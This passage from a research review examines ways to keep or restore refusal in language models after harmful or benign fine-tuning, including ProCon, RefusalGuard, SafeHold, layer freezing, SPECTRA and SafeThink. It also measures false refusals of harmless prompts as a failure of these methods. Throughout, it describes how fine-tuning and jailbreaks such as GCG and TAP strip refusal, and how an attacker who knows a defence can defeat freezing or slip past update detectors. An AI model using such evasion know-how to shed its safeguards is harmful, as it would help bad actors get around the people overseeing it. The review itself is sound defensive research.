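| Strong early penalty and safety data | 12.88% | 15.21% | 9.15% | 17.58% |
| SWAT and safety data | 24.82% | 32.00% | 11.03% | 20.91% |

The constant penalty worked well on Llama 2 and Qwen2 with benign data but barely helped Llama 3. It was also weak against harmful data, where GPT-4o's average harmfulness rating fell only from 3.76 to 3.63 on the five-point scale. The strong early phase did better in every column. With harmful data, it lowered attack success by 27.24 percentage points compared with no defence. (The paper's text gives 11.09 points, which is the gain from the constant penalty.)

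On benign data, every version of ProCon in the table came within about one percentage point of the undefended model's task accuracy or exceeded it. This makes it less likely that the penalty worked merely by limiting learning. Showing that the refusal direction itself matters would require a comparison with a penalty on a different direction.

It is harder to explain why an early penalty should protect a model through ten later epochs without one. Du and colleagues suggest that the early phase covers the period when the loss is high and the updates are large. But they report that task performance improves very little during this phase, so much of the learning must come later, when there is no penalty. Measuring the loss and the size of the updates in the later epochs would help test their explanation. Keeping a light penalty during those epochs changed attack success by no more than about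 three points in either direction.

They also compared penalising every layer with penalising only the last one. On Llama 2, attack success was 28.82% with the penalty on every layer and 48.33% with it on the last layer alone. Penalising every layer also gave lower attack success on the other two models. This fits the evidence that refusal weakens before the last layer, but a penalty summed over every layer is also stronger overall at the same $\alpha$, which could also explain the difference.

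### What the penalty adds to the safety data

The safety examples could help by training the model to respond safely and by extending the penalty to the kind of prompt where refusal matters. The second effect could be large. Suppose an input feature has strength 0.1 in ordinary training text and 2 in harmful prompts, and fine-tuning shifts representations along the refusal direction by 0.5 for each unit of that feature. Representations of ordinary tokens would shift by only 0.05, which adds little to the penalty, while those of harmful prompts would shift by 1. Adding harmful prompts to the training set would make the penalty apply to this larger shift. Du and colleagues argue more abstractly, using Fisher information, that the constraint is also weaker when the data come from only one side of the refusal direction.

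Only Llama 2 has results for the safety data alone. Adding the strong early penalty to the safety examples lowered attack success from 35.27% to 12.88% with benign data, from 46.43% to 15.21% with harmful data, and from 40.55% to 9.46% with GSM8K maths problems. The penalty therefore added a good deal to the effect of the safety data on this model. Adding the safety data to the penalty also lowered attack success, but by less with benign data (from 20.49% to 12.88%) than with harmful data (from 39.82% to 15.21%).

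This conclusion doesn't extend to Llama 3. Attack success was 62.70% with the constant penalty alone and 12.49% with safety data added. There was no run with the safety data alone, so how much the penalty contributed to the lower rate is unknown. The penalty may not have been essential, since SWAT reached 11.03% with the same data and no penalty on the refusal direction. On Llama 2, however, ProCon did much better than SWAT when both used safety data.

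A cleaner test would apply the penalty to harmful prompts without training the model on the safe answers. That would separate the effect of applying the penalty more widely from the effect of extra refusal training. The results also omit how often the models refused harmless requests, which matters because safety examples can make a model overcautious.

### Constraining edits to the activations

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri developed from their study of refusal cones, protects several directions at once. It builds on ReFT, the method that trains small edits to the activations, and applies the edits at chosen layers and tokens. For an activation $h$, the edited version is

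$$\tilde{h} = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ has only a few rows, so $Rh$ is a short list of coordinates. The learned matrix $W$ and vector $b$ give new values for those coordinates, and $R^{\top}$ maps the difference between the new and old values back into the residual stream.

If the columns of $B$ are the basis vectors of the original refusal cone at that layer, the part of the edit inside the refusal subspace is $BB^{\top}(\tilde{h}-h)$. RefusalGuard penalises its squared length:

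$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\left[\big\|B_lB_l^{\top}(\tilde{h}_l-h_l)\big\|^2\right]$$

The average is over training examples and edited tokens. A four-dimensional cone in a 4,096-dimensional activation space leaves 4,092 dimensions unpenalised, so the model should still have plenty of room to learn a task.

ProCon compares each activation with its value in the original model, so it measures all the change that has built up by that layer. RefusalGuard compares the activation just before an edit with the activation just after it. Its penalty therefore doesn't capture the change when an early edit is perpendicular to the refusal subspace but the fixed later layers turn it into movement inside that subspace. Park and colleagues found this kind of effect with their harm vectors, which became more aligned with the general harm direction in later layers.

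In practice, the penalty did reduce drift. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on the 10 harmful examples, where a rotation of 0 means that the refusal subspace has not moved. Changing $\lambda$ while keeping the same kind of edits isolates the penalty's effect:

| $\lambda$ | Subspace rotation | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.776 |
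| 0.10 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

The original model's attack success rate was also 7%, so the strongest penalty kept refusal at about its original level but lowered the task score by 3.2 points. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri did not try penalising another subspace along which training moves the activations as far, so we can't conclude from the table that the refusal subspace is special.

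Their main comparison is less informative because it sets RefusalGuard against LoRA, which changes the weights and has no penalty. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the 10 harmful examples, attack success rates on three benchmarks were 69 to 75% with LoRA and 0.9 to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on GSM8K was 76% with LoRA and 67% with RefusalGuard. After benign training on maths, medical questions or general instructions, attack success was 33 to 40% with LoRA and 3.5 to 5.5% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the trained task was about two points lower with RefusalGuard.

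The safety scores in that comparison also conflict. Llama with RefusalGuard reportedly refused 98 to 99% of harmful requests, yet 21 to 33% of its responses received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. A refusal shouldn't receive such a rating, so at least one of the measures must be unreliable. The ablation is more useful because every row uses the same kind of edits, but it reports only attack success, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

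### SafeHold and drift that shrinks as a by-product

Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, constrains what the model writes rather than its activations. They had noticed that a model can begin to refuse and then comply. After harmful fine-tuning of a Qwen coding model, 68 of 110 harmful requests had an initial refusal probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the model still produced harmful content for 52 of them. It also did so for 22 of the 32 requests with a probability above 0.9. Measures based only on the first token, such as the margin that Guo and colleagues used, could therefore make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is.

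The provider selects eight harmful prompts and writes one refusal to use for all of them. At each update, the model trains on a customer example and also processes the eight prompts, each followed by the refusal. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$$

The anchor term covers the first token of the response. If $q_i(v)$ is the original model's probability of starting its response to prompt $i$ with token $v$, and $p_i(v)$ is the current model's probability, then

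$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_v p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It becomes large when the current model assigns a high probability to an opening that was very unlikely under the original model. If the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.001 to 0.5, for example, that token alone contributes about 3.1 to the sum for its prompt. The path term is the usual training loss on every token of the written refusal, so it trains the model to continue refusing.

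The team trained five models on 300 harmful examples for two epochs. Across three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, average attack success was 95.08% without a defence and 23.05% with SafeHold. The original models averaged 52.03%, so SafeHold strengthened their refusals as well as preserving them. It also served as safety training, because it paired every customer example with eight refusals to harmful prompts.

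The refusal training seems to account for more of the benefit than the anchor does. Attack success was 71.91% with the anchor alone, 43.34% with the path term alone and 61.68% with the anchor plus training on only the first token of the refusal. The full combination was clearly better than any of these, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. When the anchor was the only defence, changing its weight moved attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 76.67% to 47.22% and then up to 92.39%. These swings may partly reflect chance, since the ablations used one training seed.

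The models defended with SafeHold refused only 2.73% of the safe XSTest prompts. The undefended models apparently refused 58.95% of them, even though they complied with nearly all the harmful requests. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' harmfully fine-tuned Llama refused none of the safe prompts. The SafeHold paper doesn't explain the undefended models' high rate, so its comparison of refusals on safe prompts needs caution.

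SafeHold reduced drift, although it has no term for directions or angles. The harmfulness direction ended an average of 54.4 degrees from the original after undefended training and 20.4 degrees from it after training with SafeHold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angle was 69 degrees without the defence and 25 degrees with it.

The probability of opening with a refusal followed a similar pattern. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 in the original models, 0.03 to 0.07 after undefended training and 0.34 to 0.77 with SafeHold. The Qwen coding model, for instance, went from 0.86 to 0.05 without the defence and only to 0.59 with it. SafeHold therefore recovered

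$$\frac{0.59-0.05}{0.86-0.05} \approx 67\%$$

of the loss. Across the five models, the recovered share was 63 to 83%.

These results complicate the case for constraining drift directly, because training a model to keep refusing can reduce drift as a by-product. Finding less drift in a safer model therefore isn't enough to show that reducing drift made it safer. The same caution applies to the ProCon plots, particularly for the runs with safety data.

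Tian and colleagues also tested SBR, a method that anchors hidden states near the output to those of the original model. The average attack success rate with SBR was 73.06%, much higher than with SafeHold. This is some evidence against relying on a hidden-state anchor alone, though the team used its own implementation of SBR and the two methods include different amounts of refusal training.

### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

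A provider can also freeze some weights during fine-tuning. The patching experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest which ones to choose, because copying the original model's state at the transition depth into the fine-tuned model restores refusal. The team froze every layer up to about that depth and fine-tuned the rest on harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the end of the network instead.

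With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 91 to 96% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on five harmful examples, compared with 0 to 5% without freezing and 16 to 24% in the control. The position of the frozen layers therefore mattered, as well as their number. The defence still worked with ten examples but had failed by 25.

Results with small amounts of harmful data varied between models. OLMo 2 7B refused 95 to 98% of requests after training on 25 examples with its lower layers frozen. Tulu and Qwen kept only some of their refusals after the same number of examples. On Yi, the control worked almost as well as freezing the lower layers. The larger OLMo wasn't a useful test because the small harmful datasets didn't remove its refusals even without freezing.

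With 100 harmful examples, freezing failed on all six models:

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition without freezing | Transition with freezing | Refusals with freezing | Unsafe answers without freezing | Unsafe answers with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 | 15 | 17 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
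| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The transition had to end up above the frozen layers, because those layers are identical in the original and fine-tuned models and patching there changes nothing. The distance it moved is more informative. In Llama it moved to ten layers above the last frozen one, but in Tulu and the smaller OLMo to only two. When Lee and colleagues froze just the first six layers of Llama, the transition stayed at layer 15.

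Damage concentrated in fewer layers could explain a large move. In the earlier 32-layer example, the damage was spread evenly over all the layers, and refusal returned once the first 17 were original. If the same damage is spread over only the top 14 layers, refusal returns once the first 26 are original. The measured weight changes fit this account. Across the freezing boundaries tested in Llama, the total update shrank to as little as 0.55 times its unrestricted size, but the average update to each unfrozen matrix grew to as much as 1.57 times.

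Freezing made the answers less harmful, even though explicit refusals disappeared. With freezing, 535 of 1,800 responses across the six models contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard, compared with 131 without it. About two-thirds of the 535 included a legal or ethical warning. In Llama, however, the share of unsafe answers barely fell.

SPPFT, an earlier defence, freezes a band of middle layers instead. When Lee and colleagues froze its published bands in four models, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still cut refusals to between 0 and 19%, and the bands worked no better than an equally wide band elsewhere. Du and colleagues had also tested SPPFT on Llama 2. After benign training, it lowered attack success from 61% to 47% but also lowered task accuracy by six points. When the data included 100 harmful examples, attack success was higher with SPPFT (76%) than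 with no defence (67%).

Freezing may still be useful when harmful examples enter a dataset by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, most of them from an ordinary task. With 5% harmful data, the partly frozen model refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 0 to 10% without freezing, and it still learned the task. With 15% harmful data, it refused only 8 to 14%. Because every dataset had 100 examples, the experiment can't show whether freezing stops working at a certain share of harmful data or at a certain number of harmful examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 5% harmful data would contain 500 harmful examples, far more than the number at which freezing failed in the other tests.

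### Customers who know the defence

A customer who wants to remove refusal may know how the provider protects it. Such a customer can defeat freezing with ordinary training on more harmful examples. Letting only the last one or two layers change helped the two OLMo models, which still refused 33 to 96% of harmful requests. The other four models refused 13% or less.

ProCon, RefusalGuard and SafeHold have not had an equivalent test. Their developers used harmful examples that were not designed with the defence in mind. A determined customer could look for data that changes the model's answers while keeping the penalty low. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-learning models complied with harmful requests while much of the original signal remained, which suggests that a penalty on the refusal direction could, in principle, stay low while the answers change. It is not yet known whether a customer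 could achieve this by choosing training examples alone. Lee and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who know about them, and reporting how much harmful data it takes to make each defence fail.

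## Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

A developer may not notice that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests until they test the finished product, or may have downloaded a damaged model from someone else. Repeating the fine-tuning with a defence in place requires the training data, which a downloader usually doesn't have. Repair methods start from the damaged model. Some edit its weights directly, some train it briefly on safety examples, and others leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates text.

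A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so this measure alone can make a repair look better than it is. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built a software library for comparing repairs and defences on the same damaged models. Their main score is the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. They warn that this score can't distinguish appropriate from indiscriminate refusal, so they separately report how often models refuse OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. Many of the repairs below lack such a test.

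### How SPECTRA edits the weights

Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, writes the original chat model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned model. It needs both models and a set of harmful prompts, but no training. It edits the matrices that one layer's attention and feed-forward blocks use to write to the residual stream.

Let $W$ be one of these matrices in the fine-tuned model. The team runs harmful prompts with responses through the model and collects the inputs to $W$ at the response tokens as the columns of a matrix $X$. They then look for the matrix $\tilde{W}$ of rank at most $\rho$ that best reproduces the outputs on those inputs:

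$$\tilde{W} = \arg\min_{\text{rank}\,\le\,\rho}\;\|WX-\tilde{W}X\|_F^2$$

Because $\tilde{W}$ has rank at most $\rho$, so does $\tilde{W}X$, which therefore can't be closer to $WX$ than the best rank-$\rho$ approximation of $WX$. A singular value decomposition gives this approximation as $UU^{\top}WX$, where the columns of $U$ are the top $\rho$ left singular vectors of $WX$, the output directions in which $WX$ is largest. Setting $\tilde{W} = \Pi W$ with $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ makes $\tilde{W}X$ equal to this approximation. The projector $\Pi$ keeps only the part of an output that lies in the subspace most active on harmful prompts.

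The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top}\Pi W$$

where $r$ is the original model's refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. However large $\rho$ is, the added matrix has rank one, because it can change the output only along $r$.

For an input $x$, let $h = Wx$ be the output before the edit. Multiplying out gives

$$h' = W'x = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

This is activation steering along $r$ with strength $\alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi h$. Plain steering adds the same amount to every prompt, whereas SPECTRA adds more when the layer already writes strongly along the refusal direction.

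For example, suppose $r$ has length one, $\alpha = 1$, and $\Pi$ removes nothing. A harmful prompt scores 3 along $r$ and a harmless one scores 1. The model refuses prompts that score above 3.5, so it currently answers both.

| Repair | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Answers both |
| Plain steering, adding 3 | 6 | 4 | Refuses both |
| SPECTRA | 6 | 2 | Refuses only the harmful one |

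Plain steering shifts both classes together, while SPECTRA widens the gap between them. A smaller constant, such as 1, would also have worked here but would leave less margin for prompts that differ from these two. But SPECTRA can only amplify what the layer still writes. If a jailbreak or harmful fine-tuning has brought $r^{\top}\Pi h$ close to zero on a harmful prompt, the edit adds almost nothing, and if the value is negative, the edit pushes the model further from refusal.

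The strength of the edit depends on the length of $r$ as well as on $\alpha$, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. The formula does not normalize $r$, so it multiplies the write by up to $1+\alpha\|r\|^2$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.07, the write would grow by at most 7% if $r$ had length 1, but by up to a factor of 8 if $r$ had length 10.

The subspace is also less selective than "low-rank" suggests. In Llama 2, it covers 2,096 or 3,096 of the 4,096 output dimensions, depending on the model. The team builds it from harmful prompts without contrasting them with harmless ones, so it probably contains most of the layer's output on any prompt. Much of the selectivity may therefore come from $r$.

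### Why the original direction works better

Chhabra and colleagues chose the direction and layer by testing the simpler edit, which has no projector, on the medical Llama 2. They tried layer 13, the best layer for the medical model's direction, and layer 14, the best for the original model's. Before the edit, GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded 31% of the time.

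| Direction added | GCG success, layer 13 | GCG success, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 4% | 20% |
| Medical model's own | 25% | 27% |
| Own minus original | 4% | 18% |

Subtracting the original direction from the medical model's own direction worked as well against GCG at layer 13, but it made the model comply with 3% of plain harmful requests, up from 0%. The team therefore used the original direction at the fine-tuned model's layer in all later experiments.

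The team attributes the difference to how selectively the edit acts. At the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first word of its response, the edit along the original direction was much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Along the medical model's own direction, it was only slightly larger, which makes the edit behave more like plain steering. Fine-tuning had weakened the signal along both models' directions to a similar degree, so the weakening can't explain the difference.

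This comparison is confounded because the two directions also come from different token positions. The medical model's direction might have been as selective as the original if it had also been extracted at the last prompt token. The medical version of Gemma 2 would be a cleaner test, because both of its directions come from the last token.

### Results and false refusals

The team applied SPECTRA to five publicly released fine-tunes. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair. GPTFuzz mutates known jailbreak templates, TAP uses another model to refine its prompts, and altered decoding changes how the model samples its words. The last column covers harmful requests from the model's field.

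| Model | Plain requests | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Altered decoding | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 9% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 18% → 10% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 30% → 23% | 17% → 7% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8% → 8% | 28% → 0% | 29% → 29% | 8% → 7% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 69% → 7% | 36% → 0% | 9% → 6% | 20% → 5% |
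| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 65% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 49% → 16% | 72% → 7% |

SPECTRA worked best on the Gemma models. It was weakest on the finance version of Llama 2, where GCG still succeeded 47% of the time and two other attacks worked exactly as often as before the repair. GCG was a fairly demanding test because it optimised its attack strings against the repaired models as well as the damaged ones.

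Only the finance version of Gemma had stopped refusing many plain requests. The Llama models still refused all of them, so for those models the experiment measures resistance to jailbreaks rather than recovery of lost refusals. Chhabra and colleagues don't report results for the original chat models, so some of the gains may go beyond restoration.

Specialist knowledge changed little. The largest drop on a general benchmark was five points, for the finance version of Gemma on yes-or-no reading questions. Scores on a test of long conversations rose in some cases and fell in others, with no clear pattern.

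To measure false refusals, the team gave each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the responses. These are the average increases over the five models, in percentage points:

| Method | How it works | Increase in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Adds the refusal direction to every prompt | 94.0 |
| CAST | Steers only when a prompt meets a condition | 61.9 |
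| Steer2Edit | Turns a steering vector into edits of individual components | 20.1 |
| SafeMERGE | Merges selected layers with those of a safer model | 15.0 |
| ROSI | Writes a refusal direction into the weights | 7.5 |
| SPECTRA | Amplifies the write along the original direction | 0.2 |

SPECTRA increased false refusals on Alpaca instructions by at most 1.3 points, which is good evidence that it doesn't cause indiscriminate refusal. The size of its advantage over other methods is uncertain, because false refusals depend heavily on steering strength and the evaluation doesn't compare the methods at settings that stop equally many attacks. CAST is designed to leave ordinary prompts alone, so its increase of 62 points suggests that its settings suited these models badly. Alpaca instructions are also an easy test. Borderline prompts like those in XSTest and OR-Bench would be more likely to reveal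 whether a repair makes the model refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Writing the direction back after harmful fine-tuning

The same idea was much less effective for models fine-tuned on harmful examples. Lee and colleagues added the original model's refusal direction to the residual stream. They tried various ranges of layers, four strengths and two rules for adding it. The best combination restored Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate to only 37%.

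On Qwen 2.5 14B, one setting restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, close to the original model's 99%. But it also made the model refuse 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original model had refused. Testing only on harmful prompts would have missed this.

Several differences could explain why SPECTRA fared better:

- **Damage.** Most of SPECTRA's models still refused plain harmful requests, so it had a working signal to strengthen. Lee and colleagues' Llama refused almost nothing.
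- **Method.** SPECTRA scales its edit to the input, while Lee and colleagues added the direction to the residual stream directly. This probably matters more for false refusals than for the low rate on Llama, since an amplifier needs a signal to amplify.
- **Layer.** SPECTRA edits one layer that the team selects for each model, and moving the edit by a single layer in the medical Llama changed GCG success from 4% to 20%. But Lee and colleagues tried many ranges of layers, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
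- **Model.** Neither team tested the other's models, and SPECTRA itself worked much better on Gemma 2 than on Llama 2.

The type of damage is probably the most important of these. Kabir and Tiganj found that restoring the refusal direction repaired models that had lost only that direction but hardly helped models trained on harmful answers. Lee and colleagues' patching experiments also suggest that harmful fine-tuning removes more than one direction from Llama. Applying SPECTRA to their fine-tuned Llama would directly test whether SPECTRA's scaling helps.

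### Removing the largest parts of the update

A defender who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other to find the update, and can then undo part of it without knowing the training data. For each matrix, a singular value decomposition splits the update into separate parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part maps one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest parts from every matrix. This could work if a short run of harmful fine-tuning affects refusal mostly through a few large parts.

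They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B after three epochs of rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices. Wherever the harmful training had removed refusal, the repair restored the refusal rate to 76–100%. Removing two random parts never raised it above 26%, but random parts are usually smaller, so this control doesn't separate the effect of the removed parts' direction from the effect of their size.

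Unlike the Qwen steering result, this repair didn't cause over-refusal. The table averages 12 runs on three of the models:

| Model | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | StrongREJECT refusals | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Repaired | 94.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

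Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. On Llama, applying LoRA to all seven types of matrix lowered the repaired refusal rate from 99% to 74% of the original model's rate. Training for eight epochs instead of three lowered it further, to 35%.

The two largest parts didn't become less dominant over that time. Their share of the update's squared length actually rose, from 50% after one epoch to about 61% after eight. But the whole update grew from 0.20 to 0.70, so the length left after the repair grew from about

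$$0.20\sqrt{1-0.50} \approx 0.14 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.70\sqrt{1-0.61} \approx 0.44$$

After eight epochs, the remainder was larger than the entire update after one epoch. It may have become large enough to suppress refusal by itself.

On Llama, an attacker who anticipates the repair can defeat it completely. The defender may also get no warning that the repair has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that uses the relative sizes of an update's parts, and set its threshold so that it flagged about 5% of benign updates. It flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

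Removing parts of the fine-tuning update can also remove what a customer wanted the model to learn. In nine runs on a mixture of task data and harmful examples, researchers removed only as many parts as needed to restore most refusals. The model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement in how closely its own answers matched them.

The team also tested a projection modelled on an earlier method, Safe LoRA. The projection mostly keeps the part of an update that lies along the difference between the chat model's weights and the pretrained model's. On Llama, after five epochs of harmful training on all seven types of matrix, the strongest version restored refusal on 88 to 96% of requests but left less than a fifth of the update's length. Shrinking the whole update to the same length, without changing its direction, restored refusal on 48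 to 78%. The choice of direction helped, but much of the recovery came from moving the weights most of the way back to their original values.

### A few safety examples or a refusal prefix

If the developer can train the model again, very little data may be enough to restore refusal. In Guo and colleagues' refusal-trained Llama 3.1 models, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised attack success on HEx-PHI to between 60 and 86%. Training the models on 10 safety examples then reduced it to 0%. Ten examples also worked for Qwen 2.5 7B. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

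The recovery training usually had little effect on general benchmarks. The one clear exception was accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, which fell from 66% to 56% in Llama and from 79% to 66% in Qwen in the models that had received the larger refusal training and then full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. The team didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so an attack success rate of 0% is strong evidence that refusal returned, but not that the models still answer harmless requests.

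*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that training on a single safety example after harmful fine-tuning can restore safety to its earlier level, however many harmful examples caused the damage. More safety examples added little safety and noticeably reduced performance on the task. Writing a direction back after harmful training, by contrast, gave poor results. Training on an example may work better because a training step can adjust many directions at once.

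Researchers often take fast recovery as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of harm in place, and Guo and colleagues cite it in support of their output-routing account. This evidence would be more convincing with a comparison to a model that never had safety training. Pretrained models also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so such a model might learn to refuse from 10 examples too. If it did, fast recovery would be weak evidence that the original safety training survived.

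The same team also tried a repair with no training, in which they made every response start with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B depended on how much refusal training the model had received before the benign fine-tuning:

| Earlier refusal training | After benign fine-tuning | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 2.1% |
| 256 examples | 85.7% | 34.9% |

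The prefix adds no knowledge about harm, so the models must still have been able to continue a refusal once it had begun. They could do this without recognising harm, since a model that has seen thousands of apologies followed by refusals might also continue the prefix into a refusal when asked for a cake recipe. Testing the prefix on harmless prompts would distinguish recognising harm from completing a familiar pattern. The larger effect in the model with more refusal training is consistent with both explanations.

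A fixed prefix makes answers to harmless requests begin with an apology too, so a developer would need a way to decide when to use it. *HyperSafe* (2026) attaches a small separate network to the fine-tuned model to score each prompt for safety, and a developer could use that score to make the decision. The fine-tuned weights don't change, so the model keeps its task ability. However, the score still needs a threshold, and a low one would block harmless prompts.

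### Repairing reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and that thinking can contain harmful help even if the final answer is a refusal. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) therefore judge both parts in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They also compared Qwen3 models with the thinking mode off and on. Turning it on doesn't change the weights, but it raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, although the 8-billion-parameter difference could be chance.

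Their repair, ESPG, trains a model on only 30 prompts without computing gradients. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and scores each copy's responses. It then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well, while pulling them back towards their starting values:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\hat{g}_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

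Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the average of the random changes, weighted by their scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. On harmful requests, the safety of the final answer counts for three-quarters of the score and the safety of the thinking for one-quarter. On harmless requests, the score depends on how helpful the answer is, so a copy that refuses everything scores poorly.

During training, the model also gets an instruction to assess each request for harm. Without it, every copy might respond unsafely to a difficult prompt, and the scores could not guide training. Latif and colleagues remove the instruction for testing, since users of an open model may not include it. ESPG made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, give fewer unsafe responses while mostly keeping its accuracy on maths problems. But the same AI judge scored responses in both training and testing, so some of the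 gain may reflect that judge's standards.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's reasoning by inserting text instead of changing activations. Its method, SafeThink, uses Llama Guard 3 to score each reasoning step. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

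Across six reasoning models that take both images and text, the average attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual maths problems stayed at about 63.5%. Cutting the reasoning short reduced attack success only to 31 to 32% and lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points. In the three models the team examined most closely, intervening in the first one to three steps was generally enough to keep the rest of the reasoning safe.

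The inserted phrase helped beyond giving the model another chance to respond. On jailbreak prompts, the best of up to 20 alternative steps sampled without the phrase still scored below the threshold. With the phrase, two samples were enough. "Wait, think again" didn't work, so the model seems to need an explicit mention of safety. These results suggest that training for reasoning made safe responses very unlikely but didn't remove the model's ability to produce them.

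With SafeThink, the reasoning model R1-Onevision resisted Hades, a set of harmful image prompts, better than Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, 69% on R1-Onevision, and 6% on R1-Onevision with SafeThink. Some of that protection comes from the external monitor. The unchanged maths accuracy is weak evidence that SafeThink doesn't cause over-refusal, because maths problems rarely look unsafe and would seldom trigger the monitor. Harmless questions about weapons, drugs or hacking would be a better test.

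Written reasoning may also make it harder to repair a model by steering its activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered one reasoning model along the refusal direction, away from refusal. Their results suggest that reasoning the model has already written can partly counteract this steering. It is an open question whether the same holds when steering restores refusal. If it does, a repair like SPECTRA would have to take effect while the model is still reasoning, because by the time the model starts its answer, its reasoning may already favor complying.
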